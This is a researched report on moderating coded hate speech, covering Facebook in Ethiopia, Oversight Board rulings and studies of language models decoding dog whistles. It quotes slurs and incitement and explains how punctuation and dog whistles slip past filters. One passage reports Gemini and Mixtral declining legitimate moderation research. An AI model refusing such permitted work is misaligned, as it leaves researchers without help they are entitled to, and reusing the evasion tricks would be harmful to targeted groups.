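In July 2021 Abiy wrote on Facebook that he would crush the "cancerous" rebels, and called them weeds. Users shared the post more than 8,000 times, and it was still online in October 2023. Taken literally, the post attacks an armed group, whereas Meta's hate speech policy protects people on grounds such as ethnicity. But less than three weeks earlier Abiy had implied in a statement that all Tigrayans were supporting the enemy, so some readers could easily have taken "weeds" to mean their Tigrayan neighbours. Facebook did remove another post in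 which Abiy urged citizens to "bury" the Tigrayan forces advancing on the capital. In October 2021 an activist with over 120,000 followers told readers that the war was with the people they grew up with and that they should rid their forest of "thorns". Facebook removed that post too, after nearly 900 users had shared it.

The moderators noticed such words as they came into use. Taye said they reported them to quality analysts, who told market specialists in Ireland, and that an answer could take months. The moderators' knowledge of coded language was therefore slow to reach the people who wrote their instructions.

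### Which Ethiopian languages Facebook could read

Much of what is publicly known about Facebook's preparations in Ethiopia comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Amnesty International read some of them and relied on press reports for others. In June 2020, staff found "significant gaps" in the data they used to spot harmful posts in the countries most at risk, including Ethiopia. Facebook had no hate speech classifier for Ethiopia in 2020, and its removal software could not read the local typeface, as in Myanmar. In 2021, the company rated Ethiopia's risk of violence as "dire" and its own ability to respond to violent and inciting posts there as zero out of three.

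People speak about 85 languages in Ethiopia. The table combines the disclosed documents with Amnesty's findings and what Meta told Amnesty in September 2023.

| Language | Automatic detection of hate speech | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | None in 2020, a priority for the first half of 2021, in use by August 2021 | Yes |
| Oromo | None in 2020, a priority for the first half of 2021 | Yes |
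| Tigrinya | None in 2020, later position unclear | Yes |
| Somali | None for Ethiopia in 2020, later position unclear | By September 2023 |
| About 80 others | No known coverage | No |

The August 2021 date for Amharic comes from an Oversight Board case in which the classifier flagged a post. The priority list dates from 2021, after the war had begun.

About 25 people, or one for roughly every 250,000 Ethiopian users, reviewed Ethiopian posts in Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya. They worked in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, which many of its former moderators have since sued over their treatment. Of all the at-risk countries, Ethiopia had the lowest share of users who finished reporting a post once they had started. Facebook blamed poor digital skills, while Amnesty also points to confusing screens and a lack of local languages.

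These documents are good evidence of what was missing and when, since employees wrote them for colleagues and had little reason to make the company look worse than it was. They do not give the share of hateful posts that stayed up. The campaign group Global Witness tested detection directly by submitting hateful advertisements, which Facebook reviews before anyone sees them. In June 2022 the Guardian reported that Facebook had failed the test. Such a test can show that a system misses explicit hatred, but advertisements may go through different checks from ordinary posts.

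Meta told Amnesty International that in 2021 it had spent more on detection, simplified its reporting tools and hired more Ethiopians to work on moderation. It "fundamentally" disagreed with Amnesty's findings and declined to answer them in detail because of the lawsuit.

### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg taught at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region, and had lived in the city for years. The account below comes mainly from his family, Amnesty and press reports of the lawsuit, and no court has tested it.

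On 9 October 2021 the Facebook page "BDU Staff", which had over 50,000 followers and no named owner, posted Meareg's photograph. The author wrote that Meareg was "hiding" at the university and had carried out "abuses". He was working there openly, so the word "hiding" made an ordinary job sound like evidence of guilt. Commenters called him a snake and a danger to the Amhara, and some used the word "junta". Others asked why anyone was warning him on Facebook instead of going to his house.

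A second post the next day named Meareg's neighbourhood. Its author accused him of helping to massacre people, assisting TPLF military raids nearby and stealing large sums of money. The post also encouraged readers to "drink his blood", according to *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), an article based on an interview with Meareg's son Abrham. Goldberg adds that other users rushed to deny the accusations.

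Abrham began reporting the posts on 14 October and tried several of Facebook's complaint categories. That month, members of Meta's "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected civil society groups a special reporting channel, also flagged the posts and raised them in two video meetings. Meta agreed only to monitor them. One partner, speaking anonymously to Business Insider, recalled being told, "We are not arbiters of the truth".

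On 3 November a group of men followed Meareg home from the university and shot him in the legs and chest. He lay in the street for seven hours while they threatened to shoot anyone who helped him. Six days later Meta published an account of its efforts to protect people in Ethiopia. It replied to Abrham on 11 November. He says one of the posts was still circulating in December 2022.

The posts range from open abuse, which takes the least knowledge to detect, to claims that no filter could have judged from the text alone.

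| Wording | Type | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to drink his blood or go and get him at home | Open incitement | Language knowledge |
| "Snake" | Dehumanizing term | Language knowledge, and who he was, to see an attack on a Tigrayan rather than a personal insult |
| "Junta" | Coded term | Code knowledge: the word had come to mean any Tigrayan |
| "Hiding" at the university, helping in a massacre and in TPLF raids | False accusation | Situational knowledge: a Tigrayan in an Amhara city in wartime, and no truth in the claims |

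The posts were in Amharic, according to one of the organizations that joined the lawsuit. By then Facebook had an Amharic classifier that could, in principle, have caught the calls for violence. Deleting only those calls would have left up the accusation, the photograph and the name of the neighbourhood, which were probably the most dangerous part because an attacker needs to know whom to look for and where.

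Software was unlikely to catch the accusation, because the same sentence about somebody else might be accurate reporting. But people who knew the situation had told Meta about these posts more than once. Meta also didn't need to establish whether Meareg had helped in a massacre to see that he might be in danger, since a page had accused him of it during a war and told 50,000 followers where he lived. A lack of language skills therefore can't explain Meta's decision about the posts.

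It is harder to establish that the posts caused the killing. Meareg's widow, Nigist Hailu, said the police told her that the attackers had called him "junta", but the word was by then too common to connect them to the page. Abrham's evidence is more specific, though second-hand. He was not there, but neighbours who saw the attack told him that the killers kept referring to the Facebook post. Tigrayans outside Tigray also faced other dangers that month, when the authorities were detaining them in large numbers. The posts may have led the killers to Meareg, or given men who already meant to attack Tigrayans a reason to pick him.

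Amnesty International describes a similar case that involved no slur. In December 2020, several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in Oromia, of supporting an armed Oromo group. One page listed him with eight others and asked readers to pass the information to the intelligence service and the police. In late 2022, men killed Itsay and a son at home. The family believes the men belonged to an Amhara militia, and relatives said the men repeated the accusations from Facebook. The attack came almost two years after the posts, so the killers could have heard the same claims elsewhere.

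### The rumour about Raya Kobo

Facebook handled another accusation very differently. In July 2021, a user wrote in Amharic that the TPLF had killed and raped women and children and looted property in Raya Kobo and other towns in the Amhara region. The user claimed that Tigrayan civilians had helped, cited residents as the source, and ended by promising to secure "our freedom through struggle".

The Amharic classifier flagged the post, and a reviewer removed it as hate speech. The user appealed, and a second Amharic-speaking reviewer upheld the removal. On 27 August Meta decided that both reviewers had been wrong and restored the post. The case then went to the Oversight Board, which ruled in December 2021 that the post broke the policy on violence and incitement. About 5,000 people had viewed the post, and one commenter wrote that the only option was to stand together for revenge.

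The classifier and two reviewers had therefore reached the right result under the wrong rule, and Meta's later correction made the outcome worse. All of them could process the language of the post, but they reached different conclusions about whether its unverified report of atrocities, which claimed that civilians had helped, was an attack on an ethnic group, a call to violence or neither.

There is a serious argument for leaving such posts up. The Board's experts told it that Ethiopian media barely covered the areas affected by the fighting and that people used Facebook to learn what was happening there. Some of the rumours were probably true. In February 2022 Amnesty published findings of killings, rape and looting by Tigrayan forces in Amhara. A rule against all unverified reports of atrocities would have silenced many witnesses, including Tigrayans reporting crimes against their own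 community. The claim about civilians is the hardest part of the Raya Kobo post to defend, because it gave readers a reason to take revenge on unarmed neighbours.

The Board also recommended an independent assessment of how people had used Facebook and Instagram to spread hatred and unverified rumours in Ethiopia, and of whether Meta's language coverage was adequate. It suggested six months for the work. Meta answered in January 2022 that it would "assess the feasibility", and Amnesty International found no sign by October 2023 that work had begun.

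### The lawsuit in Kenya

In December 2022, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, petitioned the High Court in Nairobi. Fisseha, an Ethiopian living in Kenya, says that Facebook users falsely called him a TPLF agent because of his research and that he can't safely go home. The petitioners allege that Meta failed to remove inciting posts, that its algorithm recommended such posts, and that it treats users in Africa worse than users elsewhere. They want more moderators, changes to the algorithm and a fund for victims. Amnesty's report gives the size of the fund as $1.6 billion in one place and $2 billion in another, while allAfrica's article is titled *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

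The claim about recommendations is harder to prove than the claim about removals. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a measure that rewards comments, reactions and shares. Angry comments under an accusation can therefore help it spread, and so can comments denying it. In an undated internal memo, an employee wrote that changing how posts go viral had worked best against content that could lead to violence in places like Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. In an April 2020 document, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg did not want broad use of measures milder than removal, and that the company would not launch them if they reduced engagement by much. But that employee also named Ethiopia as one of the countries where Facebook would try them temporarily.

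This is decent evidence that ranking could spread dangerous posts and that Meta knew it. It doesn't show how many people saw the posts about Meareg through the algorithm's recommendations rather than by already following the page, and only Meta has those figures. The claim about removals needs less evidence, mainly the reports people sent and the answers they received.

Meta first asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia and that Kenya's constitution does not apply abroad. Its contractor in Nairobi had stopped moderating in March 2023. Meta also called the case a contract dispute, which Facebook's terms of service reserve for courts in California. The petitioners replied that they were suing over violations of their rights, not over a contract, and that the moderators who left the posts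 up had worked in Nairobi.

On 3 April 2025, Judge L. N. Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya rejected Meta's application in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) and let the case go ahead. The judge held that the court could consider acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya that "may impact on observance of human rights beyond Kenya", and referred the case to the Chief Justice, who is to appoint a bench of at least three judges. Kenyan courts strike out a claim only when it is plainly hopeless, and the judge made no finding that Facebook had contributed to anyone's death.

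Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025). In October 2026 Martha Dark of Foxglove, a campaign group that supports Abrham, told Goldberg that the Court of Appeal could rule on jurisdiction "any day now".

Meanwhile, the High Court set a hearing for 12 November 2026. Gathimba reported the day before that the court was due to hear Meta's objections to the petitioners' application to add new evidence. No outcome seems to have been published by early December. Almost four years after the petition, the judges have yet to hear the main claims, and they may never do so if Meta wins its appeal on jurisdiction.

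## Rulings on single words and images by Meta's Oversight Board

Everyone who judged the Raya Kobo post could read it, but they disagreed about which rule it broke, if any. Meta's Oversight Board has decided several cases in which a similar dispute depended on a single word or image. The Board publishes its evidence and reasoning, so its decisions are a good record of how informed people work out a coded or ambiguous meaning.

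### What the Board can order

The Board began work in 2020, and its members include academics, media veterans and civil society figures, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*. Meta funds it through a trust and has agreed to do so until the end of 2028, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. When a user appeals, the Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta must comply. Meta must respond to the Board's wider recommendations within 60 days but doesn't have to follow them. It can also ask the Board for a non-binding opinion on one of its policies.

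Five members prepare each full decision, and a majority of the Board approves it. The five can commission translators and regional researchers, invite public comments and send Meta written questions, resources that moderators working through a queue of posts don't have.

### A Burmese word for China and the Chinese

In April 2021, two months after Myanmar's military coup, a Facebook user wrote in Burmese about how to cut off the army's money and proposed giving tax revenue to a group of legislators who opposed the coup. The post also said that people in Hong Kong had moved their banking to Britain because the "ta-yote", which can mean either China or Chinese people, tortured them. A swear word, shortened to a dollar sign, came before "ta-yote". Facebook's rules prohibited swearing at people because of their national origin, but not attacks on countries.

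According to the Oversight Board's *Myanmar bot* decision, the post at issue had about 500,000 views and nobody reported it. Facebook came across it while gathering training material for a classifier. Its software had picked out a shared copy, which a reviewer labelled as hate speech. A bot then located the original, two more reviewers also judged it to be hate speech, and Facebook removed it. A fourth reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The user asked the Board for a review by "someone who understands Myanmar Language", but all four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team.

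Under an unpublished rule for this kind of ambiguity, Facebook treated the phrase as an attack on Chinese people as well as on China, unless the author made clear that they meant only the state.

The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. Its two translators, one inside Myanmar and one outside, both took "ta-yote" to mean the state and expressed no doubt when the Board asked whether the word was ambiguous. The disputed sentence criticized Hong Kong's financial policy, which a government sets, and the rest of the post was about depriving a military regime of funds. The post also used terms that the Myanmar government and the Chinese embassy use to address each other. The Board also considered the lack of user reports, while admitting that an unreported post isn't always harmless. This evidence is weaker than the rest, since readers who disliked Chinese people would have had no reason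 to complain.

Facebook had reason to be cautious, because anti-Chinese feeling was reportedly growing after the coup, and an alleged arson attack on a Chinese-financed garment factory in Yangon had injured, trapped or killed several Chinese people. But the reviewers knew the language, and they had no code to learn, because both meanings of "ta-yote" are in ordinary use. They needed to know enough about the situation to connect the sentence with an argument about money and the coup. As members of a Burmese team, they may well have had that knowledge, but the default rule gave them little discretion to use it. The Board also recommended that Facebook give moderators its internal guidance in the language they review.

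### A pun on washbowls

In November 2020, near the end of a war between Armenia and Azerbaijan that killed several thousand people, a user posted old photographs of churches in Baku, the Azerbaijani capital. The user wrote in Russian that Armenians had built the city, complained about the destruction of their heritage there, and described Azerbaijanis as nomads with no history by comparison. The post called Azerbaijanis "taziki", which means "washbowls". Removing the first letter of the singular, "tazik", leaves "azik", a derogatory term for Azerbaijanis that was on Facebook's internal list of slurs.

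Facebook removed the post, and the Board upheld the removal in its January 2021 decision, *Armenians in Azerbaijan*. A linguistic report that the Board commissioned confirmed the link between the two words. The insult also supported the user's main argument, that Azerbaijanis were inferior. The user had put a full stop between each letter of the word, which the Board took as an attempt to get past Facebook's software. This interpretation is convincing, because someone writing about household goods would have no reason to separate the letters.

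This case depended mainly on code knowledge, which Facebook had because it had compiled its slur list with regional experts and civil society groups. A filter using the same list would still have made mistakes. A search for the string "aziki" would also catch advertisements for washbowls, the same kind of mistake Facebook made with "kalar" and chairs. Searching only for whole words would miss the pun. Both searches would also fail because of the full stops unless the software removed them first.

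Board members disagreed about whether the insult justified removing the whole post. One minority thought the danger was too remote and preferred milder measures, such as a warning screen or limits on the post's spread, because removal had also deleted discussion of a matter of public concern. Another minority considered the comparison with an object offensive but not dehumanizing, and doubted that it would contribute to violence. The majority gave more weight to the war and to the risk that such insults build up on a platform and make attacks more likely.

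### The Pied Piper of Knin

In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page with over 50,000 followers posted an edited version of Disney's Pied Piper cartoon. The rats in it represent Serbs, although nobody in the video mentions Serbs. The narrator says that rats and humans lived together in a city until the rats wanted a "pure rat country" and began persecuting the humans. A piper then lures the rats into a tractor, they disappear forever, and everyone lives happily ever after.

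In the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision of June 2022, members set out the clues that identified the rats as Serbs:

- The sign at the city entrance reads "Knin" instead of "Hamelin". Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of 1991 to 1995. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the expulsion, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians.
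- The piper comes from Čavoglave, the home village of the lead singer of Thompson, a band known for an anti-Serb song about the war.
- The rats sing about Momčilo Dujić, a Serbian Orthodox priest who led Serbian resistance forces in the Second World War.
- Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people now refer to tractors to humiliate or threaten Serbs.

Many viewers understood all this, and comments beneath the video confirmed the connection. Users reported it 397 times, 362 of them for hate speech. Yet Croatian-speaking reviewers assessed it about 40 times and decided each time to leave it up. After a certain number of these decisions, Meta's software automatically rejected further reports. No reviewer passed the video to Meta's specialist teams, who are allowed to consider an author's intent. By then it had over 380,000 views.

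When the Board chose the case in January 2022, Meta decided that the video broke the spirit of its hate speech policy but not the letter, and removed it. Later, while drafting its explanation for the Board, Meta concluded that the video also broke the letter. It never told the 397 people who had reported the video that it had changed its mind.

The Board overturned the original decision, with no recorded dissent. It also found that the video contained a violent threat. Meta had denied this, arguing that supporting an expulsion without violence is not a threat of violence. The Board answered that expelling people by force is violence, and that the tractor referred to a real expulsion.

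To understand the video, a viewer needed situational knowledge of the war and code knowledge of what a tractor means in that setting. Croatian-speaking reviewers very probably had some of both. But Meta had told them to apply the letter of the policy and not to judge intent, and the Board inferred that they had looked for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. That would explain why so many reviews agreed, though the decision includes no testimony from reviewers, and some may have taken the video for satire. The Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers to count implicit references to a group if people would reasonably understand them.

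### "Shaheed" and the cost of a fixed rule

The Arabic word "shaheed" can mean bearing witness. People also use it for someone who dies in a war, an accident or an attack, or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Extremists use the word to honour people who die while killing others. Arabic has far more digital text than Burmese, but Meta removed harmless Arabic posts on a large scale because it had decided in advance what this word meant.

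Meta keeps a private list of people and organizations it has designated as dangerous, based partly on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. It translated "shaheed" as "martyr" and assumed that anyone who used the word for a listed person was praising that person. It removed these posts even when they were news reports, neutral discussion or condemnation, which it otherwise allowed. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" had probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

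The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an advisory opinion of March 2024, gives examples of posts that the rule would remove. A resident might complain about the condition of a road named after a listed person, or a human rights defender might condemn the state's summary execution of such a person. Meta accepted that it was removing speech that praised nobody. It had begun a review of the rule in 2020, but the review ended without agreement, and in February 2023 Meta asked the Board for advice.

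After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Board delayed its opinion on the word "shaheed" and commissioned more research. Analysts reviewed over 12,000 public posts containing the word and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. The sample leans towards harmless uses because the analysts could not see posts that Meta had already removed. Meta could see them, and told the Board that the crisis had not changed how people used or understood the word. That supports the Board's general view but doesn't show how many of the removed posts praised violence.

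The Board advised Meta to remove a reference to a listed person as "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence. These were an image of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, and a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Even then, the Board said, Meta should leave up reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. The Board rejected some of the six signals Meta had suggested, such as military language, as too broad. A reader needs knowledge of the situation to tell mourning or reporting from praise, but the old rule had required reviewers to ignore it.

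A minority of the Oversight Board would have kept the ban on "shaheed" or allowed the word only where an exception such as news reporting clearly applied. Some argued that terrorist groups use it to glorify killers, that this can draw in recruits, and that the danger justified the loss of harmless speech. Others preferred to err on the side of safety because nobody had adequate data on either the harm or the wrongful removals. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, also warned in *Shaheed* (2024) that the looser rule could promote violent content, and it urged Meta to put more resources into enforcing the rules that remained.

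### Opposite assumptions, opposite errors

| Expression | How Meta first handled the ambiguity | Result | Knowledge that settles the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ta-yote" | Assumed that it meant the people as well as the state | Wrong removal | Situational |
| "Taziks" | Recognized the pun and considered the whole post | Removal upheld | Code, with the war as context |
| Knin cartoon | Apparently looked for an explicit mention of Serbs | Wrongly left up, then removed | Code and situational |
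| "Shaheed" for a listed person | Assumed praise | Many wrong removals | Situational |

Meta assumed the worst meaning of "ta-yote" and "shaheed" and deleted political speech, news and mourning. Its reviewers seem to have taken the Knin cartoon literally, and they left up a celebration of ethnic cleansing. Neither assumption would work everywhere. Meta would have left up a slur if it had taken "taziks" literally, and it would have deleted many harmless cartoons if it had assumed the worst of every one about vermin. It avoided both errors in the "taziks" case because it knew the slur behind the pun and read the rest of the post.

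A lack of language knowledge doesn't explain any of the three errors. But these cases are weak evidence of how often it causes errors elsewhere, because the Board chooses difficult cases, and posts that nobody at Meta can read are unlikely to have well-documented review histories.

### Applying the reasoning to millions of posts

One objection is that no company can commission two translators and a historian for every doubtful post. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report*, the Board received 558,235 appeals that year and issued 65 decisions, or one for about every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half of the 65 were short decisions in cases where Meta had already reversed its original decision. The Knin decision came six months after the video.

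Meta raised a narrower version of this objection over "shaheed". If reviewers first had to establish that a post was news, neutral discussion or condemnation, they would need much more time and make more mistakes. A fixed rule at least produces consistent results. The Board accepted that Meta needs automation and that many of the proposals it had received, including having people with local knowledge review every such post, would not be feasible.

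But a Board decision can lead to guidance that others apply to posts the Board never judges, and "shaheed" is the best example. Meta drafted new guidance around the three signals and tested it on a sample of real posts from the markets where the word was common. In July 2024 it reported, in Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”*, that the signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and it adopted them.

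The Board's data team later compared the months before and after the change and found that the daily number of posts containing "shaheed" with over 50,000 views was 19.5% higher afterward. This is consistent with fewer wrongful removals, but the team had no comparison group, and fighting in Gaza and Lebanon could also have changed how often people used the word. The figure also doesn't separate mourning from praise, so it can't show whether the minority's worry was justified.

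Decisions can also supply test cases. A developer could use "taziks" to write an advertisement for washbowls, the insult with and without full stops, and a post condemning the insult, then check whether a classifier removes only the insults. This would reveal failures on a single word that are not visible in an overall score. The Oversight Board criticized Meta for measuring accuracy only across the whole policy on dangerous people and organizations. Meta replied that it had begun to measure accuracy for different types of violation.

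A wrong decision can also spread through training data. Facebook had used the Burmese post as an example of hate speech to train a classifier, so the Board told the company to relabel the post as harmless. Otherwise the classifier might have learned to repeat the reviewers' mistake on other criticism of China.

Another case offers some evidence that a ruling on one post can change a system. Instagram's software had removed a Brazilian picture about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared on the image in Portuguese. On the Board's advice, Meta improved its software's use of text on images. Over 30 days in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 posts to human review that Meta would previously have removed, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). That is a small number for Instagram,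 but far more than the Board could consider itself.

Coded language is harder to turn into guidance than a visible weapon, which reviewers can recognize without knowing anything about the dispute. The tractor in the Knin video is a threat only to viewers who know about the events of 1995. If reviewers are told that implicit references count, they can act on what they already know, but they aren't told what a tractor means. Guidance can also be wrong about a word. In *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the Oversight Board found that Meta should not have classed the Kenyan term "tugeges" as a slur when a user posted it in a comment about voters.

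The Board also receives the fewest appeals from some of the regions that most need help. In 2024, only 3% of appeals came from sub-Saharan Africa and 7% from Central and South Asia, compared with 33% from the United States and Canada. A ruling on content in a less common language might still improve Meta's systems for that language, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because Meta has declined to publish its classifiers' accuracy by language or region.

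## What language models know of English, French and Chinese codes

Researchers outside the platforms have tested how well language models recognize coded language, mostly in English. English, French and Chinese have far more digital text than Burmese or Amharic, so these tests indicate how much of the problem remains when training text is plentiful. Models could explain many well-known codes, especially when someone pointed out the word, but they did much worse when they had to find the codes themselves.

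### The 2023 glossary and GPT-3

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) published a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, most of them from the United States. They drew on academic work, news coverage, blogs and community wikis, and gave each entry an explanation and at least one real example. The entries cover many targets, including 76 that are racist (mostly anti-Black), 73 that are antisemitic and 73 that are transphobic. *IYKYK* (De Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly describes the glossary as a list of 300 antisemitic dog whistles.

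The glossary's compilers used it to test GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence to complete, such as "'Cosmopolitan' means". Antisemites use "cosmopolitan" for Jewish people. Some prompts defined a dog whistle or added the word "secretly". They tried 480 terms and variants with 12 prompts each, and one of them checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

The answers contained the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time with neither hint and 54.3% of the time with both. GPT-3 explained 80.3% of the dog whistles correctly at least once, but that measure is generous because a moderator would not know which of 12 answers to believe. The results also varied widely by type.

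| Dog whistles | Answers with the hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| From politics and other offline speech | 56.0% |
| From the internet | 29.4% |
| Name of a person or institution that stands for a group | 61.8% |
| Group label that draws on a stereotype | 49.7% |
| Arbitrary group label | 26.1% |
| Islamophobic | 65.4% |
| Racist | 53.2% |
| Antisemitic | 46.2% |
| Transphobic | 22.9% |

Arbitrary labels are hard to decode because the words have no connection to the groups they stand for. Users of the forum 4chan, for example, replaced slurs with the names of technology companies. A reader who knows the stereotype of Jews as rootless might guess what "cosmopolitan" means, but can't work out from a search engine's name which group it refers to.

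Mendelsohn and colleagues also asked GPT-3 to produce dog whistles. It came up with 45% of those in the glossary, including 69.4% of the political and offline ones but only 12.9% of those from the internet. About a third of the frequent suggestions the researchers checked were wrong. Some of these errors were openly hateful claims about a named group rather than coded language.

In a small trial on five real messages, GPT-4 identified both the dog whistle and its meaning in two. Another message contained the question "Did you see Kyle?", which imitates the sound of the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 recognized the message as white supremacist but gave an irrelevant explanation about a hand sign. That answer would still have counted as a success in a filter that needed only a yes or no.

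### Toxicity scores

The researchers also used the glossary to measure how much a dog whistle helps a hateful sentence get past a filter. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of short, controlled examples for testing hate speech classifiers, and filled the gap in each with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader is to find it toxic.

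Perspective gave sentences with dog whistles lower toxicity scores on average than the same sentences with slurs or ordinary names for the groups, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Surprisingly, sentences with slurs also scored lower on average than sentences with ordinary names. The gap was widest for antisemitic slurs, perhaps because Perspective did not recognize some of them as words for Jewish people. So even in English, the tool seems to have failed to recognize some open abuse.

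A low score for a dog whistle may be accurate by Perspective's standard, since many readers would not notice anything toxic. But a platform that removes posts based on that score will leave the attack up.

### Telling the coded use from the ordinary one

A platform with a glossary still has to identify which posts use a word in its coded sense. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two ways.

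The study first compared four models with 62 online workers on 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. The workers judged correctly whether a dog whistle was present 66.8% of the time, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4 without examples and 86.7% for Google's Gemini with a few examples. Gemini also gave the correct definition in 73.5% of cases, compared with 47.3% for the workers, who had a list of options to choose from. These results don't make the models experts, because dog whistles are meant to escape the general public and the study didn't compare the models with people who study extremists.

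In the other test, the researchers told the model a term's secret meaning and asked it to pick out the coded uses from about ten sentences containing the term. "Soy", for example, usually refers to the bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as effeminate. The test had 124 sentences and 13 terms. To reduce errors, the researchers repeated the question up to five times and kept only the answers that never changed. GPT-4's precision on coded uses reached 96.2%, but it missed more of them.

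Kruk and colleagues then applied the method to 100,000 excerpts from Reddit and the US Congress, and GPT-4 labelled 16,550 as coded. They checked 400 of these by hand and found a precision of 85.3%. A drop from the earlier test was to be expected, since that test covered only 13 terms and the new collection contained 298.

Some of the errors came from the glossary. It lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but one Reddit user had applied the word to liberals who support gay and transgender rights. If such uses count as correct, precision rises to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors involved speakers who referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney told Congress that people in the Muslim world feared a campaign against terrorists was becoming a war against Islam. A filter that removed her remark would repeat Facebook's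 mistake of deleting posts that criticized the word "kalar".

Safety measures also stopped models from discussing some hateful text, which moderators need them to do. Gemini's interface blocked some answers even after the researchers had switched off the adjustable filters for harassment and harm, and the French model Mixtral sometimes declined the task.

These results are encouraging for platforms that already know a code. The researchers had told GPT-4 what "soy" could mean, so it only had to interpret the sentence correctly.

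### Searching for codes that are not on the list

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2025), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, set a harder task. In FETCH!, a system receives a large collection of posts and a few known dog whistles, and has to find others in the same posts. The researchers revealed a fifth of the dog whistles that occurred in each collection and kept the rest as answers.

The study used three collections of posts. The easiest was the Silent Signals collection from Reddit, where every post supposedly contained a dog whistle. Another had about 300,000 posts from Gab, a platform popular with the far right. The most realistic had 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained an expression from the glossary.

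Older methods did badly. One of them, Word2Vec, learns which words appear in similar contexts and suggests the words used most like each known dog whistle. On the tweets, about 3% of its suggestions were correct, and it found 1.5% of the missing terms.

The researchers' own method, EarShot, works as follows:

1. A small language model converts each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Posts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
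2. For every post with a known dog whistle, the system finds the post with the closest vector. The two need not share any words.
3. The system extracts possible dog whistles from these neighbouring posts. In the direct version, a language model lists them. In the filtered version, a classifier or language model first discards posts that seem harmless, and a keyword program then picks out the most important words in the rest.

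The table gives precision and then recall for each method's best setting. The researchers chose these settings using a version of the F1 score that gives more weight to precision, to reduce the work for human reviewers.

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec, single words | 5.5% / 8.4% | 1.6% / 4.1% | 3.0% / 1.5% |
| EarShot, direct | 20.3% / 56.3% | 3.0% / 13.6% | 0.9% / 60.3% |
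| EarShot, filtered | 14.9% / 13.5% | 14.8% / 1.7% | 10.0% / 1.5% |

The tweets contained roughly 140 dog whistles left to find. The direct version found about 85 of them, but its precision implies that a person would have to read through something like 9,000 suggestions. The filtered version made about 20 suggestions, two of them correct. Neither version would help a moderation team much, although a team with enough staff might prefer the longer list.

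The filtered version has a basic flaw, because it discards posts that a hate speech classifier labels harmless and so is likely to discard well-disguised ones. On Gab, mostly explicit slurs remained after filtering. All versions missed emojis and had trouble with recent terms and with phrases that people mostly use innocently, such as "Federal Reserve".

The scores also don't clearly measure how well a system discovers new codes. Sasse and colleagues acknowledge that the "emergent" dog whistles in the test were already known, and that the language models may have seen the glossary in training. That could inflate recall. But a system that found a new code would lose precision, because the code would not be on the answer list. The models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so a larger one might produce fewer false suggestions.

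### The vocabulary of extremist forums

Extremist groups also invent words, some of which aren't hateful and just show that the writer belongs to the group. For IYKYK, de Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist forum. Doctoral researchers who specialize in these groups judged 3,050 candidate words from each forum and accepted 1,401 from Incels and 399 from Stormfront as in-group vocabulary.

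Seven models then made the same judgments. The best, Meta's Llama 3.3, reached an F1 score of 0.80 on Incels and 0.64 on Stormfront. Incels users build many words from the same parts, such as the ending "-cel", which makes the words easy to spot. Without the 570 words that contained one of seven common parts, the best score on Incels fell to 0.71.

The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 to define 300 words from each forum, and experts graded the answers. For Incels, 44.7% of its definitions were correct when the prompt gave only the word and a definition of in-group language, and 90.3% were correct when the researchers added fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word. For Stormfront, ten posts brought the share to 73.5%, little better than one post. The researchers suspect this is because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols. For example, Llama took an acronym for a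 Ku Klux Klan motto to mean "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount" in a post where the surrounding words gave no clue to the real phrase.

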